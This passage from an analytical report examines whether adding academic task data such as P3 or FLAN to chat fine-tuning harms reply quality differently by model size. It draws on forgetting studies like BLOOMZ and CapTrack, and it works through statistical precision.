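The finding that P3 lowers the score doesn't depend on the guess that the standard deviation is 20 points. If scores must lie between 20 and 100, their standard deviation can't exceed 40, and even then the 7B loss would be 2.4 standard errors from zero. The growth in the loss is more sensitive to the assumptions. A prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others, so the models' errors aren't independent, and testing them all on the same prompts makes comparisons more precise. If any two models' scores had a correlation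 of 0.5, the growth of 0.8 would be 1.4 standard errors from zero. But the published average weights all eight skills equally, however few prompts tested each one, which may make it less precise.

The calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which is probably a bigger problem. If retraining a model on the same data typically shifted its average score by one point, the 7B loss would still be 2.4 standard errors from zero, but the growth of 0.8 would be only 0.5 standard errors from zero, and the growth from 1.6 to 4.2 only 1.1.

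Repeating the training runs wouldn't be enough to settle the question. Even if every run gave identical results, a 0.8-point increase would need about 5,000 prompts to reach two standard errors under the original assumptions. An experiment with only a few hundred prompts could easily miss a real change with size or show a false one.

### Task tuning hurt small models in the 2021 FLAN experiment

A different kind of experiment did find that the effect reverses with size. In Wei and colleagues' tests, task tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks in models with between 422 million and 8 billion parameters and improved it in models with 68 and 137 billion. The unseen tasks were natural language inference, commonsense reasoning and factual questions answered from memory. They tested no sizes between 8 and 68 billion, so the effect could reverse anywhere in that range.

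Their capacity explanation also covers the gain in large models. A large model uses some of its capacity on the training tasks too, but it also learns to follow instructions and has enough capacity left to do so on new tasks.

Later results suggest that no fixed size separates models that benefit from models that don't. Training on P3 alone raised LLaMA-2's average on NLP benchmarks at both 7B and 13B. The smallest Flan-T5, with 77 million parameters, scored 6.7 points higher than its T5 counterpart. Those benchmarks partly resemble the training tasks, so they are an easier test than Wei's. The later models also had different pretraining and, for Flan-T5, a much larger task collection. Any of these differences could have changed the model size at which tuning starts to help.

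These results all compare tuned models with untuned ones on academic tasks, so they don't measure C(N). Tuning could make a small model worse at unseen tasks and still improve its replies, if the model learned to stop once it had answered.

### Forgetting by model size

More recent evidence about size comes from research on forgetting, in which further training makes a model worse at something it could already do. The quantity of interest is

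F(N) = S(before further training, N) − S(after further training, N).

C(N) instead compares two models that start from the same base and train on different data. A chatbot trained on a mixture could have a high alignment cost without having forgotten anything, because it may never have learned to write full explanations.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found that larger models forgot more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model already tuned on a task collection, on five new tasks in turn: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing questions, explaining, and writing headlines. After each task they measured the percentage fall from the original score on several benchmarks, and averaged these falls. The table shows the results on MMLU's exam questions.

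| BLOOMZ size | Score before | Score after all five tasks | Average fall | Distance from chance (25%), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B | 27.2 | 23.8 | 9.5% | +2.2, −1.2 |
| 1.7B | 28.7 | 24.5 | 10.7% | +3.7, −0.5 |
| 3B | 30.0 | 24.3 | 14.6% | +5.0, −0.7 |
| 7.1B | 33.1 | 25.6 | 18.4% | +8.1, +0.6 |

The average fall nearly doubles from the smallest model to the largest. But all four models ended up within about a point of the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The 7.1B model lost more because it started with a higher score, as Luo and colleagues suggest.

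On reading comprehension, the effect of model size depends on the measure. The average drop in score grew from 18.0% at 1.1B parameters to 26.8% at 7.1B. But the questions have four options, so a fairer measure is how much of its lead over random guessing each model lost by the end. By that measure, the smallest model lost 81% and the largest lost 66%.

The starting model also made a large difference. At 7 billion parameters, performance on MMLU fell by an average of 34.6% for LLaMA and 18.1% for Alpaca, which is LLaMA tuned on varied requests. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest BLOOMZ models.

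Other studies differ on whether forgetting increases or decreases with model size. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measures how well a model still predicts its pretraining text after fine-tuning. Small models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, while larger ones lost a smaller share. That smaller share still represented more wasted computing time, because pretraining the larger models had taken so much more of it.

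*RL's Razor* (2025) reports no change with size when Qwen 2.5 assistants with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but at every size the gain on science questions came with a similar loss in other abilities.

Pretraining loss and benchmark accuracy don't always track reply quality. Training on P3 made replies worse but raised some benchmark scores, and a model could predict web text as well as before while answering every user in one word.

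### Recent assistants up to 80 billion parameters

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring chat quality in *CapTrack*. They fine-tuned seven models already trained as assistants, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The medical version of the training data had about 30,000 medical examples and 30,000 general ones. Some of the medical examples resembled academic tasks, such as flashcards and questions about whether a passage describes a causal relationship.

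GPT-4o-mini then compared each fine-tuned model's replies with the original assistant's on AskDocs, a set of requests for medical advice. If fine-tuning had made no difference, the win rate would be about 50%.

| Family | 4B | 8B to 14B | 70B or 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 35.1% | 30.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3 | not tested | 8.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 13.4% | 13.7% | not tested |

All seven models got worse, even though the test covered the subject they had just been trained on. Comparing each model with its earlier version also avoids the problem of small models' scores starting near zero.

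The results only weakly suggest that size helps. The largest model in each family did best, but the middle Qwen model did worse than the smallest, and Gemma's two results are practically the same. The larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one, but they come from different releases (3.3 and 3.1), so the difference may not be due to size alone. Family mattered at least as much as size, since the 4B Qwen model did far better than the 12B Gemma. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarises an earlier comparison by Haque that found a similar pattern, with some models degrading sharply and others barely changing.

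Thede and colleagues ran a much wider set of tests and found no consistent relation between model size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citing sources, where small models lost more. After fine-tuning on legal data, small and medium models also accounted for most of the loss in math and in how fully replies covered the expected points. The mix of models in each size group may partly explain this, because Gemma and Llama generally lost more than Qwen, and the study had no large Gemma model.

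Reply length hardly depended on model size either. Fine-tuning on legal data cut a combined measure of length by 39% for Gemma and 36% for Llama, but by only 3% for Qwen.

These win rates don't measure C(N), because the original assistants had already been through their developers' full training, and the study didn't train comparison models on the general data alone at every size. In a separate test on the medium-sized models, replacing the legal mixture with Tülu 3's general data didn't consistently reduce forgetting. Some of the loss may therefore come from retraining a finished assistant on any new set of written answers.

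The loss was also reversible. After the researchers trained the fine-tuned models further on preferences between pairs of replies, all seven beat their original versions, with win rates between 59% and 87%. Some improvement was likely because the preference data included medical advice similar to the test. Still, a loss that appears after supervised fine-tuning may not remain in the assistant people use.

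Han and Takahashi tested public fine-tuned models at 8 and 27 billion parameters as well as the smaller ones. Developers had tuned different models for different purposes at each size, so comparing results across sizes wouldn't isolate the effect of size.

None of these studies is a controlled test of C(N) above 13 billion parameters, or on a model released since 2025. Such a test would compare a model trained on chat data alone with one trained on the same chat data plus P3 or FLAN. Other researchers may have run one. The larger models covered here were trained on other kinds of task data, or on mixtures that changed several things at once.

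### Testing the capacity explanation

The capacity explanation predicts that C(N) shrinks as models grow. The losses in pretraining knowledge fit this prediction well. The AskDocs results and the 2021 FLAN experiment partly fit it.

The evidence on chat quality in mixed training doesn't show smaller drops in larger models. Adding P3 lowered chat quality at least as much in the 13B model as in the 7B model, the additions to Open Assistant lowered it equally at both sizes, and mixing in math and code lowered it more as the models grew. Under the assumptions used earlier, the 95% confidence interval for how much larger the P3 drop was at 13B than at 7B runs from about −0.8 to +2.4 points. If the drop was smaller at 13B, the difference was therefore probably less than a point, though allowing for variation between training runs would widen that range. Wang and colleagues also used the same maximum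 learning rate for both models, and it may have suited one better than the other.

Capacity may still limit how much a model remembers but have little effect on how it replies. Learning to stop after a word or two takes very little capacity compared with storing facts or predicting web text, so even a very large model could pick up that habit. A larger model would then avoid becoming a worse chatbot only if it were better at recognizing which requests call for a short answer. Going from 7B to 13B may not improve that much, and the P3 experiment doesn't show whether going to 70B would.
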